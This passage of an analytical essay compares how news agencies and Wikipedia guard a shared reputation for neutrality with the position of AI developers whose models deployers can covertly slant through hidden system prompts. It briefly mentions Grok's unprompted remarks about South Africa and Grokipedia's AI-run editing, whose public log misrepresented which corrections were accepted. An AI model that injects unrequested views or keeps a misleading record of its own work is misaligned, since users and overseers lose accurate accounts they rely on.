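News agencies, or wire services, gather news and sell it to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. They have supplied partisan newspapers since the nineteenth century, so they had to protect a reputation for neutrality long before AI developers did. The Associated Press (AP), an American agency, claimed in a 2025 lawsuit that four billion people get news from it every day, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *AP reporters barred from White House events over editorial style policy* (2025). Most of them read or hear it through other outlets.

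Like the developer of a base model, a news agency sells the same product to clients with opposed politics, and each client adds its own headline, pictures and opinion columns. For example, the American public broadcaster PBS News ran a story by two AP reporters, *Judge extends order blocking Trump from banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026), on its website. Two weeks later Netscape's web portal ran another AP story about the same dispute, Kellman's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (2026), under business news. A conservative and a socialist paper could print either story under opposite headlines, and readers who trusted the agency might extend some of that trust to the headline.

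### Why an agency might avoid taking sides

The usual explanation for news agencies' neutrality is commercial. A cooperative whose owners disagree about politics can't easily take a side. The AP began in 1846 as an arrangement among New York newspapers to share the cost of gathering distant news, and its customers soon included papers loyal to rival parties. Lawrence Gobright, its Washington agent during the Civil War, said he kept to facts and left out comment because his dispatches went to papers of all political views.

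Suppose an agency serves 60 Republican papers and 40 Democratic ones, each paying $1,000. If it slants its copy toward the Republicans, it can charge their papers 10% more. This brings in an extra $6,000 but loses $1,000 for every Democratic paper that cancels, so the slant is profitable only if fewer than six cancel. The agency's incentive to stay neutral therefore depends on whether its clients can switch to another agency.

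There is some evidence that agency copy changed newspapers too. The journalism scholar Donald Shaw studied how Wisconsin papers covered presidential campaigns and found that bias fell in the 1880s, as they printed more telegraph news. But the historian Michael Schudson objected in *Discovering the News* (1978) that objectivity did not become American journalism's main ideal until after the First World War, decades after the AP had grown large. He attributed the ideal largely to a loss of faith in facts, which wartime propaganda and the new public relations industry had encouraged. Editors could also buy neutral dispatches from Washington while keeping partisan reporters at city hall.

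Despite this objection, the commercial account still explains why agencies had a reason to be neutral. It explains much less well why their clients would become neutral, and there is no reason to expect a neutral base model to make deployers neutral either.

### Owners, rules and signatures

The AP is still a not-for-profit cooperative, and its American member newspapers and broadcasters elect its board. This makes it hard for one party or one rich buyer to capture, but joint owners who can exclude dishonest members can also exclude rivals. Until the 1940s, members could make it very hard for a local competitor to join. The Chicago Tribune, which opposed President Roosevelt, used this power against the Chicago Sun, which supported him. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that the AP's membership rules broke antitrust law.

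The AP also publishes a stylebook that guides its journalists' wording, which leaves them less room to choose a flattering term for one side and a harsh one for the other. Attribution, the practice of telling readers who made a claim, also makes it harder to favor one side. For example, Kellman attributes the accusation to the three outlets, gives President Trump's position, and notes that the White House had not yet responded to the outlets' latest filing.

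Contracts typically let a client shorten a story, but not change its meaning and keep the agency's name on it. Agencies can't check every page, but a changed story is easy to detect because the original is also in circulation. In 2008 a website run by the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, automatically replaced the word "gay" with "homosexual" in AP copy. Readers soon noticed a report that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual".

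### The Reuters Trust Principles

Reuters, then a British agency, adopted its main safeguard of neutrality in 1941, under pressure from a wartime government. *William Haley and the Trust Principles*, an article on The Baron, a website for current and former Reuters staff, recounts that the agency's head, Roderick Jones, was forced out and that the government got the successor it wanted. Two associations of British newspapers became the agency's owners through a trust. William Haley, a director, then persuaded the other directors to add written principles committing Reuters to integrity, independence and freedom from bias, modelled on those of the Manchester Guardian.

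When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it needed a way to stop a buyer from discarding the principles. According to Thomson Reuters, its present parent company, the solution was a special share held by a separate body, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. The share's voting power increases in certain circumstances, such as when someone tries to gain control. The body's directors, known as trustees, come from fields such as diplomacy, journalism and public service.

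It is less clear how much the trustees can do. The Baron's *Principles and power* describes asking their chairman whether they could block a takeover and, if not, what they were for. One of the principles is that no single interest, group or faction should dominate Reuters. Yet in 2008 the trustees supported its sale to Thomson, a Canadian company, which gave the Thomson family a majority of the combined business. They may have been right that Reuters needed a strong owner, but they did not keep to the rule when it became expensive.

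The trustees also do not investigate slanted stories. The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) reports that their chairman at the time, the former Danish foreign minister Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said they were not a committee that hears and judges complaints. They try instead to make sure that everyone at the company knows the principles. They act more as a check on ownership than as judges of articles, so a reader who suspects bias still has to complain to the editors. The body remains active, and Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in January that Stephen Toope had become its chairman.

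### The election of 1876

The AP's conduct in the American presidential election of 1876 fits the commercial account poorly. William Henry Smith, who ran its western organisation, was a close friend of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes. Smith had worked for Hayes's nomination and used the agency to help the campaign. Western Union, the telegraph company that carried the dispatches, also favoured the Republicans, and its managers reportedly let Hayes's allies read telegrams between Democrats. Democrats began calling the agency the "Hayesociated Press".

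The AP was in a strong position to influence readers because most papers outside the largest cities depended on it for national news. RosenblumTV, a media blog, says the AP supplied 80% of the stories in the nation's newspapers, but the blog is a weak source for an exact figure.

Historians can't isolate the effect of some favourable articles before the election, because so much happened after the voting. Hayes won by a single electoral vote after both parties had claimed victory in several southern states. State boards there threw out enough counties to produce Republican majorities, including one of 45 votes in Florida, according to American Heritage. Telegrams that later leaked from Western Union's files showed that Democrats had also tried to bribe the boards.

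This seems to have done the AP very little harm. Hayes appointed Smith head of customs at the port of Chicago, and in the 1880s Smith became general manager of the combined western and New York agencies. Democratic papers were angry, but few could replace the AP, which had the best terms with the dominant telegraph company. In the example of the 100 newspapers, almost none could cancel. Readers in 1876 were also used to party newspapers and may not have expected neutrality, so there was less trust to lose.

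### Britain's secret payments to Reuters

The British government's arrangement with Reuters was more discreet. In the late 1960s, the government wanted more Reuters coverage of the Middle East and Latin America. The Information Research Department, a Foreign Office section set up in 1948, negotiated the deal. The department covertly produced anti-communist material, according to the BBC's *How the UK secretly funded a Middle East news agency*. The Baron's *Britain 'secretly funded Reuters' in 1960s and 1970s* (2020) quotes a secret 1969 document that promised "discreet Government support" for the Reuters services in the two regions. The money reached Reuters as higher subscription payments from the BBC.

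According to an AP report on the Canadian site iNFOnews, officials disguised the payments to protect Reuters' reputation for independence. They knew that Reuters would keep control of its articles, and there is no sign that the stories contained more falsehoods than usual. But the government influenced which regions got more coverage, and it expected to benefit. If a newspaper editor in Cairo had known who was paying, they would probably have read the new service more warily. By the test for partisan chatbots, the arrangement was therefore exploitation, even if every article was accurate.

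The Trust Principles had been in force for 28 years, but they did not prevent the contract. A rule against domination by one interest is effective against a hostile buyer, whose bid everyone can see, but much less effective against a contract that the agency's own managers want to keep secret.

*Britain secretly funded Reuters in 1960s and 1970s*, Reuters' own report in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, notes that an authorised history had disclosed the funding in 1992. Press coverage still presented it as a revelation when the government released the files in 2020. The files added detail, including the department's leading role in the negotiations. Reuters conceded that the arrangement had been contrary to its principles, and said that no government controls what it produces.

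No client is known to have left Reuters over its deal with the Information Research Department. By 1992 the department had been closed for 15 years, and the managers who made the deal had moved on. Exposure in 1970 could have done Reuters far more harm, especially in countries that already suspected it of serving British interests. The episode fits the part of premise 5 that concerns timing, since those who used the reputation benefited at once and left any harm to their successors. It gives no evidence that trust in other agencies fell.

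### "Gulf of America"

The AP's dispute with the White House differs from both earlier cases because the agency lost something by following its rules. In January 2025 President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be called the Gulf of America. The AP kept the old name, which is more than 400 years old and which readers abroad would recognise, while acknowledging the new one. It adopted Trump's change from Denali to Mount McKinley because that mountain lies entirely within the United States. The AP applied the same standard to both names, as evenhandedness requires, and reached different answers. Many of Trump's supporters still saw the decision to keep "Gulf of Mexico" as political.

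On 11 February the White House began excluding AP reporters from events. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote in an email that the White House had singled out the AP because the agency's stylebook "is used by many as a standard for writing and editing", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's account of the lawsuit. The AP's reputation had given it influence over other people's wording, and that influence made it a more attractive target.

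In April 2025, a district judge ordered the White House to restore the AP's access. A week later, the White House abolished the place reserved for a wire service in the press pool, the small group of journalists who follow the president and report for the rest of the press. The AP had shared that place with Reuters and Bloomberg, which had done nothing to provoke the change. One agency's quarrel hurt the others because an official treated them as a group, a kind of spillover the psychology experiments did not cover.

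In June, an appeals panel suspended most of the judge's order by two votes to one, reasoning that the president may choose journalists for spaces like the Oval Office by their viewpoint. According to the decision, officials had openly tied the exclusion to the stylebook (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The full court left the suspension in place in July (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *The Associated Press v. Budowich*, 2025). The two sides argued the appeal itself on 24 November 2025 (Bauder, *AP, Trump administration argue press-access case before federal appeals court*, 2025). Two of the three judges signalled that Trump was probably within his rights, according to The Washington Times (2025).

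A newer case has gone better for the press so far. CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another district judge, Timothy Kelly, found that the White House had probably violated the First Amendment by banning the three outlets. Kelly concluded that the real reason for the ban was that Trump believed their reporting was inaccurate and biased. On 28 October the outlets told the court that the White House was still keeping them out of the Oval Office and Air Force One.

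The AP's loss of access is well documented, but its effect on readers' trust is not. Readers may well have split by party, with some admiring the AP for holding out and others concluding that it had joined the opposition.

### From agency copy to an assistant's answer

A news agency resembles a base model in how it supplies others, but the two differ when someone tries to check whether the supplier has been fair.

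| | Agency copy | An assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Fixed, and the same for every client | Written afresh, and varies by user, instructions and sources |
| Who sees it | The public and rival editors | Usually one user |
| Name on it | The agency's, often with a reporter's | The deployer's, sometimes without the base model's |
| Changes by the client | Anyone can compare them with the original | Often hidden in a system prompt |
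| Commercial pressure | Opposed clients must accept the same text | Each deployer can order its own slant |

The difference in commercial pressure may matter most. An agency that slants its copy toward one party annoys the other party's newspapers, because every newspaper receives the same copy. A developer can sell its model to both a Republican campaign and a Democratic one, and give each the slant it wants without offending the other. So the incentive that is supposed to have kept the AP neutral hardly applies to a developer's sales to deployers. It still applies to a product like ChatGPT, whose default answers have to satisfy users of both parties, though personalisation weakens it.

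Slant is also harder to check in an AI assistant than in a news dispatch. Suppose 1,000 editors receive a slanted dispatch and each has a 1% chance of noticing. About ten will notice, and any of them can show the rest the slanted sentence. If 1,000 users of a voter app get slanted answers, about ten may also notice, but each has only a private conversation. The deployer can call it a fluke, and nobody can tell from one answer what the other users read. Auditors like the Princeton researchers can get around this, but they have to create the kind of evidence that rival editors already have in the dispatch.

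A news agency's signature is another safeguard that doesn't transfer easily to AI assistants. The AP's name on a story helps readers because the client can't change the story much. If a campaign app displayed the name of a famous base model while a hidden instruction slanted its answers, the name would make the campaign more credible. Trump Media gained some credibility from Perplexity's name when it launched Truth Search AI. Naming the model would still help people direct their complaints, but it would protect the developer's reputation only if deployers were limited in what they could change, or at least had to disclose that they had changed something.

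The comparison between news agencies and AI developers holds best for public rules on contested wording. A developer can decide what to call a disputed gulf, and explain why, before it knows which party will object. The AP's experience suggests that a public rule won't prevent an attack and may even attract one. But unlike an unwritten habit of fairness in a model's training, the AP's rule gave outsiders a standard to check the agency's conduct against and gave a judge something to rule on.

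Trustees like those at Reuters are a more doubtful model for AI companies. They protect against a change of owner, but the 1969 payments required only the cooperation of a few managers and an invoice that looked plausible. A similar body at an AI company would miss such a deal unless it could read the company's contracts with large customers and the instructions in its products.

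## How Wikipedia protects a shared claim to neutrality

Reuters' managers could hide their deal with the British government because outsiders couldn't watch them work, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers work in public. Anyone can edit most articles, and the site keeps every earlier version, along with the date of each change and the account that made it. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about its wording. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit organisation, owns the name and runs the servers but leaves the articles to the volunteers. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, so a great many strangers share one reputation for neutrality. Some of them have exploited that reputation for money, and others for a political cause.

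### The policy and its two companions

According to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), English Wikipedia's first written policy, in February 2001, was to take a "neutral point of view". Editors must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic, and do so fairly, in proportion and, as far as possible, without bias of their own.

Wikipedia protects its neutrality largely by describing disputes without joining them. An editor may write that a critic called a law cruel, but not that the law is cruel. This rule applies to value judgments even when hardly anyone disagrees with them. OpenAI wants its models to state plainly that genocide is wrong, whereas a Wikipedia article may only report who has condemned it as evil. Facts that nobody seriously disputes need no attribution, because "some believe that the sky is blue" would suggest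 a doubt that doesn't exist.

Editors must also weigh views by their support in reliable sources. If nine in ten reliable accounts attribute a dam's collapse to poor maintenance and the rest attribute it to an earthquake, the article should give maintenance most of the space and present the earthquake as a minority view. A theory that only a handful of people hold gets no mention, except perhaps in an article about the theory itself. Unlike Stray's rule for assistants, this rule doesn't depend on what the public believes.

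Two companion policies make Wikipedia's neutrality policy workable. Under "verifiability", readers must be able to check that a claim comes from a reliable published source. Under "no original research", editors may not add their own conclusions, even by combining sources. If one newspaper reports that a mayor bought a house from a builder, and another that the builder later won a city contract, an editor can't write that the mayor was returning a favour unless a source says so. People who disagree about politics can then argue about the narrower question of what the sources say. But this makes the choice of sources decisive, and Wikipedia's critics now concentrate on that choice.

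### One sentence about abortion

In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) quotes the sentence about it in DeWine's Wikipedia biography, which reports that he signed the "Heartbeat Bill", "prohibiting abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected". The sentence describes what the law does without praising or condemning it, and the quotation marks show that "Heartbeat Bill" is somebody's name for it.

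Even so, one side could object to the phrase "fetal heartbeat". Many doctors prefer "cardiac activity" because, they say, an embryo has no developed heart at six weeks, when doctors can usually first detect the pulsing. An editor who agreed could change the phrase at once. If another editor changed it back, the two would have to discuss it on the talk page and produce reliable sources. They might agree to attribute "fetal heartbeat" to the law.

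Disputes on Wikipedia can end without anyone changing their mind. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, cite earlier research on two camps that fought over gun control. Neither persuaded the other, but they agreed on how to express each point of view.

### How slanted the articles are

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu measured slant in 70,668 articles about American politics by looking for 1,000 phrases that Democrats and Republicans in Congress had used at different rates in 2005. Republicans, for example, were more likely to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax". At least one of the phrases appeared in 28,382 articles. Those articles had an average slant of −0.09 in January 2011, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative numbers are Democratic.

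Wikipedia's average slant moved from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.07 in 2010, which is close to neutral. Editing accounted for little of this change. Articles created from 2004 onwards started between −0.03 and −0.05, and as they multiplied they pulled the average toward zero. Articles created in 2002 started at −0.53 and still averaged −0.29 eight years later, so someone who looked up one of them in 2010 typically still got a slanted article.

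The method has a weakness, since "civil rights" is one of the phrases most associated with Democrats, and a fair article on civil rights has to use it. So Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles with the Encyclopædia Britannica's articles on the same topics. The Wikipedia articles leaned more toward the Democrats and were further from neutral overall. But they were also more than twice as long on average (4,113 words to 1,778), which left more room for partisan phrases. Per word, they were slightly closer to neutral than Britannica's.

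Heavily revised articles were the least biased. Doubling an article's revisions was associated with a 0.01 decrease in bias, while doubling its length was associated with a 0.02 increase. At those rates, an article that doubled in length would need four times as many revisions to stay equally neutral, and the average article in the sample already had 1,924. These are correlations, and something else about popular articles may keep them neutral. Still, they suggest that open editing reduces bias slowly, and mostly in articles that many people edit.

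Having many editors helps keep Wikipedia neutral only if those editors disagree. Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016), in *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, measured the slant of 2.9 million contributors by the direction in which their edits moved articles. Slanted contributors were 8% more likely to edit an article that leaned the other way than one that leaned their own way, and they became less extreme with experience. Part of the 8% may come from how slant was measured. A fair-minded editor who deleted Democratic slogans from one-sided articles would be counted as a Republican drawn to Democratic articles. Her edits would also be good for Wikipedia, but they wouldn't show that people with opposing views were engaging with each other. In 2019 Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that politically mixed groups of editors wrote better articles than one-sided groups,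 though they measured quality, not neutrality.

More recent studies also find a mild lean to the left. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for a conservative think tank, measured the emotional tone around 1,628 political terms and names, and found that right-of-centre public figures tended to appear in more negative passages than left-of-centre ones. A negative tone could reflect a politician's actions or newspaper coverage of them, as well as editors' prejudice. But Bayer (2024), in a review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* for Wikipedia's own volunteer newspaper, accepted that the report contained ample evidence of a "mild to moderate" bias.

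### Editors for hire

In October 2013 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that volunteers had blocked more than 250 accounts that seemed to be paid to promote organisations or products. Many were linked to Wiki-PR, a Texas company that claimed to manage pages for 12,000 people and companies. Its clients wanted readers to mistake advertisements for independent articles, which makes this exploitation by the same test that applies to partisan chatbots.

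The volunteers banned Wiki-PR, and the Foundation's lawyers told it to stop. In June 2014 the Foundation changed its terms of use to require anyone who edits for pay to disclose it. The rule didn't stop people who were willing to lie. In August 2015 volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles in a case they named Orangemoody, after the first account they had identified. The accounts' operators looked for people and small businesses whose draft articles reviewers had rejected, and offered to get the drafts published for a fee. Some posed as senior editors and later demanded monthly payments to protect the articles.

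A blocked editor can open a new account within minutes, so the culprits suffered little of the harm, consistent with premise 5. But Wikipedia could undo the damage. Once volunteers had traced an account, they could list everything it had written and delete the text, so the next reader didn't see it. A journalist who exposed a covert campaign app would have no such list, because the app's answers would be scattered across thousands of private conversations.

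### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia exists in more than 300 languages, and each edition governs itself. Volunteers elect administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. A group of administrators with far-right views used these powers to take over Croatian Wikipedia. An expert commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded in 2021 that the group had controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020. The group had blocked or driven away editors who objected. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, including those at the Jasenovac concentration camp.

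Croatian Wikipedia is the closest parallel to a partisan deployment on somebody else's model, because a local group decided what appeared under a name that belonged to the Wikimedia Foundation. The edition had the same name, logo and software as English Wikipedia, so a Croatian teenager doing homework had no obvious reason to trust it less.

Unlike a campaign group's system prompt, the articles, edit histories and blocks were public throughout, and Croatian newspapers were writing about them by September 2013. Openness did not fix the problem because the complaints were about the same people who had the power to act on them. The Foundation could have stepped in, but it leaves content to the volunteers, and did so here for years. The group lost control only after volunteers from other editions became involved and the leading administrators lost their powers.

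The damage to other editions seems to have been small. In 2013 Croatia's education minister, Željko Jovanović, warned pupils that much of Croatian Wikipedia was unreliable and suggested that they use the English edition instead. One politician's advice doesn't measure public opinion, but it shows that a critic could blame the captured edition without blaming Wikipedia as a whole. That distinction was easy to make because the editions are in different languages. It would be harder to make between two apps that are both called AI assistants and answer in English.

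The capture of the Croatian edition also exposed a weakness in the rules. Risker reports that many smaller editions had no written neutrality policy, or only a link to the long English one. In June 2026 a group of volunteers proposed a short standard for every edition that no local majority could overrule. A sceptical editor replied under Risker's article that consensus on Wikipedia often comes down to a vote, so the majority would also decide what the new standard means. If so, the Croatian administrators would have had the votes to interpret the standard themselves.

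### The fight over sources

Wikipedia's American critics mostly accuse it of leaning left, and their best argument concerns its sources. Editors keep public lists that rate the reliability of news outlets. AllSides, a company that rates the media's political lean, found that editors had rated 22 of the 29 right-leaning outlets it checked "generally unreliable" or worse, and 84% of left-leaning outlets "generally reliable". Since editors weigh views by their support in reliable sources, these lists affect how much space each side gets.

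The figures could mean that editors are prejudiced against conservative outlets, or that those outlets publish more false stories. To tell which, someone would have to check a sample of articles from both groups of outlets without knowing who published each one. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, demanded in 2025 that it abolish its source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same topic. Competing articles would please partisans on both sides but, like personalised assistants, would leave people who disagree without a shared source to settle the argument.

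Politicians joined the criticism that same year. In April the acting US attorney for Washington questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status, and in August two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into organised attempts to bias articles. Wikipedia, like the AP's stylebook, had become a target because it influenced what other people read.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk, who called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", responded with a rival called Grokipedia, written by his company xAI's Grok model and launched on 27 October 2025. Musk had promised a "massive improvement" over Wikipedia, according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles, and *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of those examined were derived from Wikipedia's, which anyone may copy under a free licence. The other articles examined were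 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. That comparison relies on Wikipedia's ratings, which Musk disputes, but few people would defend Grokipedia's 42 citations of Stormfront, a Nazi website.

For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the minister's favour. Grokipedia's articles were most favourable to ministers from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia's favoured those from socially liberal parties. The percentages themselves mean little, because DeepSeek called 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The ranking is more reliable, since all four models, including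 Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia.

Koch and Posztos used a language classifier to estimate how conservative the author of each biography of an American politician seemed. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a biography on Grokipedia that seemed more conservative than the one on Wikipedia, as did 53% of Democrats. Grokipedia's sentence about the Ohio law, for instance, begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". For members of Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias, on average, was

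0.067 + 0.227i

where i is the politician's voting record, from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and a positive result means that Grokipedia is further to the right. A conservative at +0.5 moves right by 0.18, and a liberal at −0.5 moves left by 0.05.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' differences instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as a supporter would. They also found no significant extra shift for Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had spent money on. But Republicans' biographies gained conservative language and hardly any liberal language, while Democrats' gained about equal amounts of both. The classifier also can't distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes someone who does. And since the study compares the encyclopedias only with each other, part of the shift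 could be a correction of Wikipedia's own lean.

Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia more clearly in how people can challenge its content. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok had also become the main source of suggestions. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no decisions on suggestions after late April and a backlog of 13,002. An apparent mass rewrite in March had also corrupted the public log. Nine of ten early corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appeared as "rejected", although the article seemed to include them. Adair's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) reports that updates resumed in late September. Adair, a journalism professor, found 32 errors in the article about himself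 and a second article that merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thought Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because it had found details and context they had missed.

### Whether trust in Wikipedia fell

There is too little polling to tell whether public exposure of Wikipedia's scandals has damaged its contributors' shared reputation. In August 2014, ten months after the Wiki-PR affair, the pollster YouGov found that 64% of people in Britain trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, slightly more than the 61% who trusted BBC journalists. Many people in Britain therefore still trusted Wikipedia after the affair, though many had probably never heard of it. To detect a fall in trust, YouGov would have needed to ask the same question before the affair.

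The attacks on Wikipedia since 2025 may have split opinion of it by party, because nearly all the prominent attackers are on the American right and warnings about ChatGPT's politics made people more suspicious of ChatGPT. Repeated polls of both parties' supporters could show whether this has happened. Usage figures are a poor substitute, because people may keep using Wikipedia whatever they think of its politics, simply because search engines list it first. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate of 6.7 million visits to Grokipedia in June 2026, which is tiny compared with Wikipedia's audience.

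Many people also encounter both encyclopedias through AI assistants. By March 2026, assistants and AI search tools had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. They had cited Wikipedia about 25 million times, or 70 times as often. A ChatGPT user can therefore get an answer based partly on text written by a competitor's model, and may not notice unless they look at the links.

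### What an AI market could copy

| What Wikipedia has | What assistants have now | What they could have |
|---|---|---|
| A public history of every change | Private answers, and instructions that are often hidden | A public history of instructions, but only samples of answers |
| Talk pages, where opponents can win a change | Published rules that the company alone can change | Public argument about the rules |
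| One owner of the name | No owner of "AI assistant" | Owners of particular brands or labels |
| The same article for every reader | Answers that vary by user | The same default answer on contested questions |

Of Wikipedia's protections, edit histories would be the easiest for AI developers to copy. After Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025, xAI began publishing its system prompts, so outsiders can see some of the changes. This works only if the published record is complete, and Grokipedia's log shows the risk of relying on records that a company keeps on itself. Published prompts also don't show what a developer changes by retraining the model, since nobody can read a political instruction in the billions of numbers that make up a model.

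Talk pages would be harder to copy because they give opponents a way to change an article for everyone. A conservative editor who wins an argument about DeWine's biography changes the page that liberals read too. AI developers could invite public argument about their rules for abortion or disputed place names, but the developers would still decide, and nobody could discuss each of the millions of answers their assistants give every day.

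The AI market most clearly lacks a single owner of the name. The Wikimedia Foundation could have taken the name away from the Croatian administrators at any time, but nobody has that power over the term "AI assistant". A developer owns its brand and controls access to its model, so it could act faster than the Foundation did if it knew about a problem. Outsiders spotted the trouble on Croatian Wikipedia by reading its pages, but Perplexity said it couldn't even see how Trump Media had set up its search tool.

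## Ways to protect the reputation, and their costs

A developer can refuse to let a campaign group use its model, though nobody can stop the group from calling its app an AI assistant. Other proposals would make deployers tell users more, have outsiders test their products, or involve the government. A more radical idea is for each brand to earn its own reputation instead of sharing one. All of these have drawbacks, some of which affect people who have deceived nobody.

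### What developers forbid

OpenAI has the strictest rule on campaigns. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to use its models to summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, or to run a chatbot for the public. The voter app in the opening example would break these rules even if it announced its politics on the first screen.

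A slanted app about policy might not break OpenAI's rules on campaigning. OpenAI defines campaigning in terms of candidates, parties and ballot measures, and its Model Spec lets a deployer have the model oppose affirmative action. A group could build a "policy explainer" that never names a candidate or party but argues against everything one party stands for. OpenAI counts implied advocacy as campaigning, so it could object, but someone there would first have to notice the app and decide what it implied.

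Anthropic used to have a similar ban. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* ruled out all campaigning and lobbying, including chatbots that pretend to be candidates. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* has no general ban on campaigning, so a chatbot that campaigned openly for a party seems to be allowed. The policy concentrates on deception. Users may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content or messaging intended to influence public opinion", run networks of supposedly independent websites, or plant material of disguised origin for AI systems to find. These rules describe the lookalike local news sites well, but they bind only operators who use Claude.

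Google and xAI say less about politics. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" if the aim is to deceive. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "deceptively impersonating a real person" but doesn't mention elections.

| Developer | Chatbot that openly campaigns | Chatbot that campaigns covertly | Must the deployer reveal whose model it uses? |
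|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Banned | No |
| Anthropic | Apparently allowed | Banned if it hides its sponsor | No |
| Google | No specific rule | Banned if it deceives people about democratic processes | No specific rule |
| SpaceXSI | No specific rule | No specific rule | Apparently yes |

None of the four policies forbids slant itself. A deployer could limit its chatbot's sources to a dozen friendly outlets, as Trump Media apparently did, and still comply with all four policies as long as it didn't campaign for anyone or lie about itself.

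Developers also find out about violations late. OpenAI stopped requiring deployers to register their applications in November 2022 and now relies on monitoring. It has since brought back prior approval for platforms that give others direct access to its models, but not for apps that merely use a model to power their own features. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes automated classifiers that look for violations and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. A classifier might well catch a system prompt that tells the model to favour a party, but it could miss a list of permitted websites, which looks much more innocent.

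### Models that nobody can switch off

In January 2024, OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections. The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* adds that the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't read the system prompt or withdraw access. Retraining a model to lean left or right is also relatively cheap, according to Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), which tested one model of each kind.

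Refusing a partisan deployer still makes the project harder, because the deployer loses a famous name and perhaps a better model, and has to do more of the technical work. Refusal also protects the developer's own brand. If OpenAI refuses, for example, journalists can't blame ChatGPT for a later scandal. Refusal does less to protect the reputation assistants share, because users who hear that "an AI chatbot" misled voters may trust all assistants less, whichever model it ran on.

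A complete ban also stops campaigns that mislead nobody. A city council candidate might want a clearly labelled chatbot that can explain her housing plan to voters at any hour and in four languages. Her better-funded opponent can hire people to do that. Voters would know whose side her chatbot was on, so it would exploit hardly anyone. OpenAI says its limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which is a reason to ban such chatbots temporarily, but not permanently.

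### Telling users what they are using

Deployers could be more open about the base model, the system prompt, the sources and their politics. Naming the base model is the easiest of these, and SpaceXSI's policy nearly requires it by forbidding deployers to offer "services that appear to be from you, when they are in fact from SpaceXSI". Knowing the name helps users direct their complaints, but it can also make a slanted app seem more credible.

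Publishing the system prompt would expose an openly biased instruction but not a subtly biased one. A deployer that told its model to "always mention the cost to taxpayers" would tilt every answer about public spending without naming a party, and could defend the instruction as good journalism. Honest deployers might also object, because competitors could copy prompts that took months to develop. They could instead show their prompts to an auditor in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

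A published list of sources can mislead readers about where an assistant's answers come from. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a state-funded but independent Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The service's fairness mattered a great deal because Iceland was about to vote on whether to resume membership talks. Adding a list of trusted websites to the assistant's system prompt raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Across 287 answers based on web searches, the assistant never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

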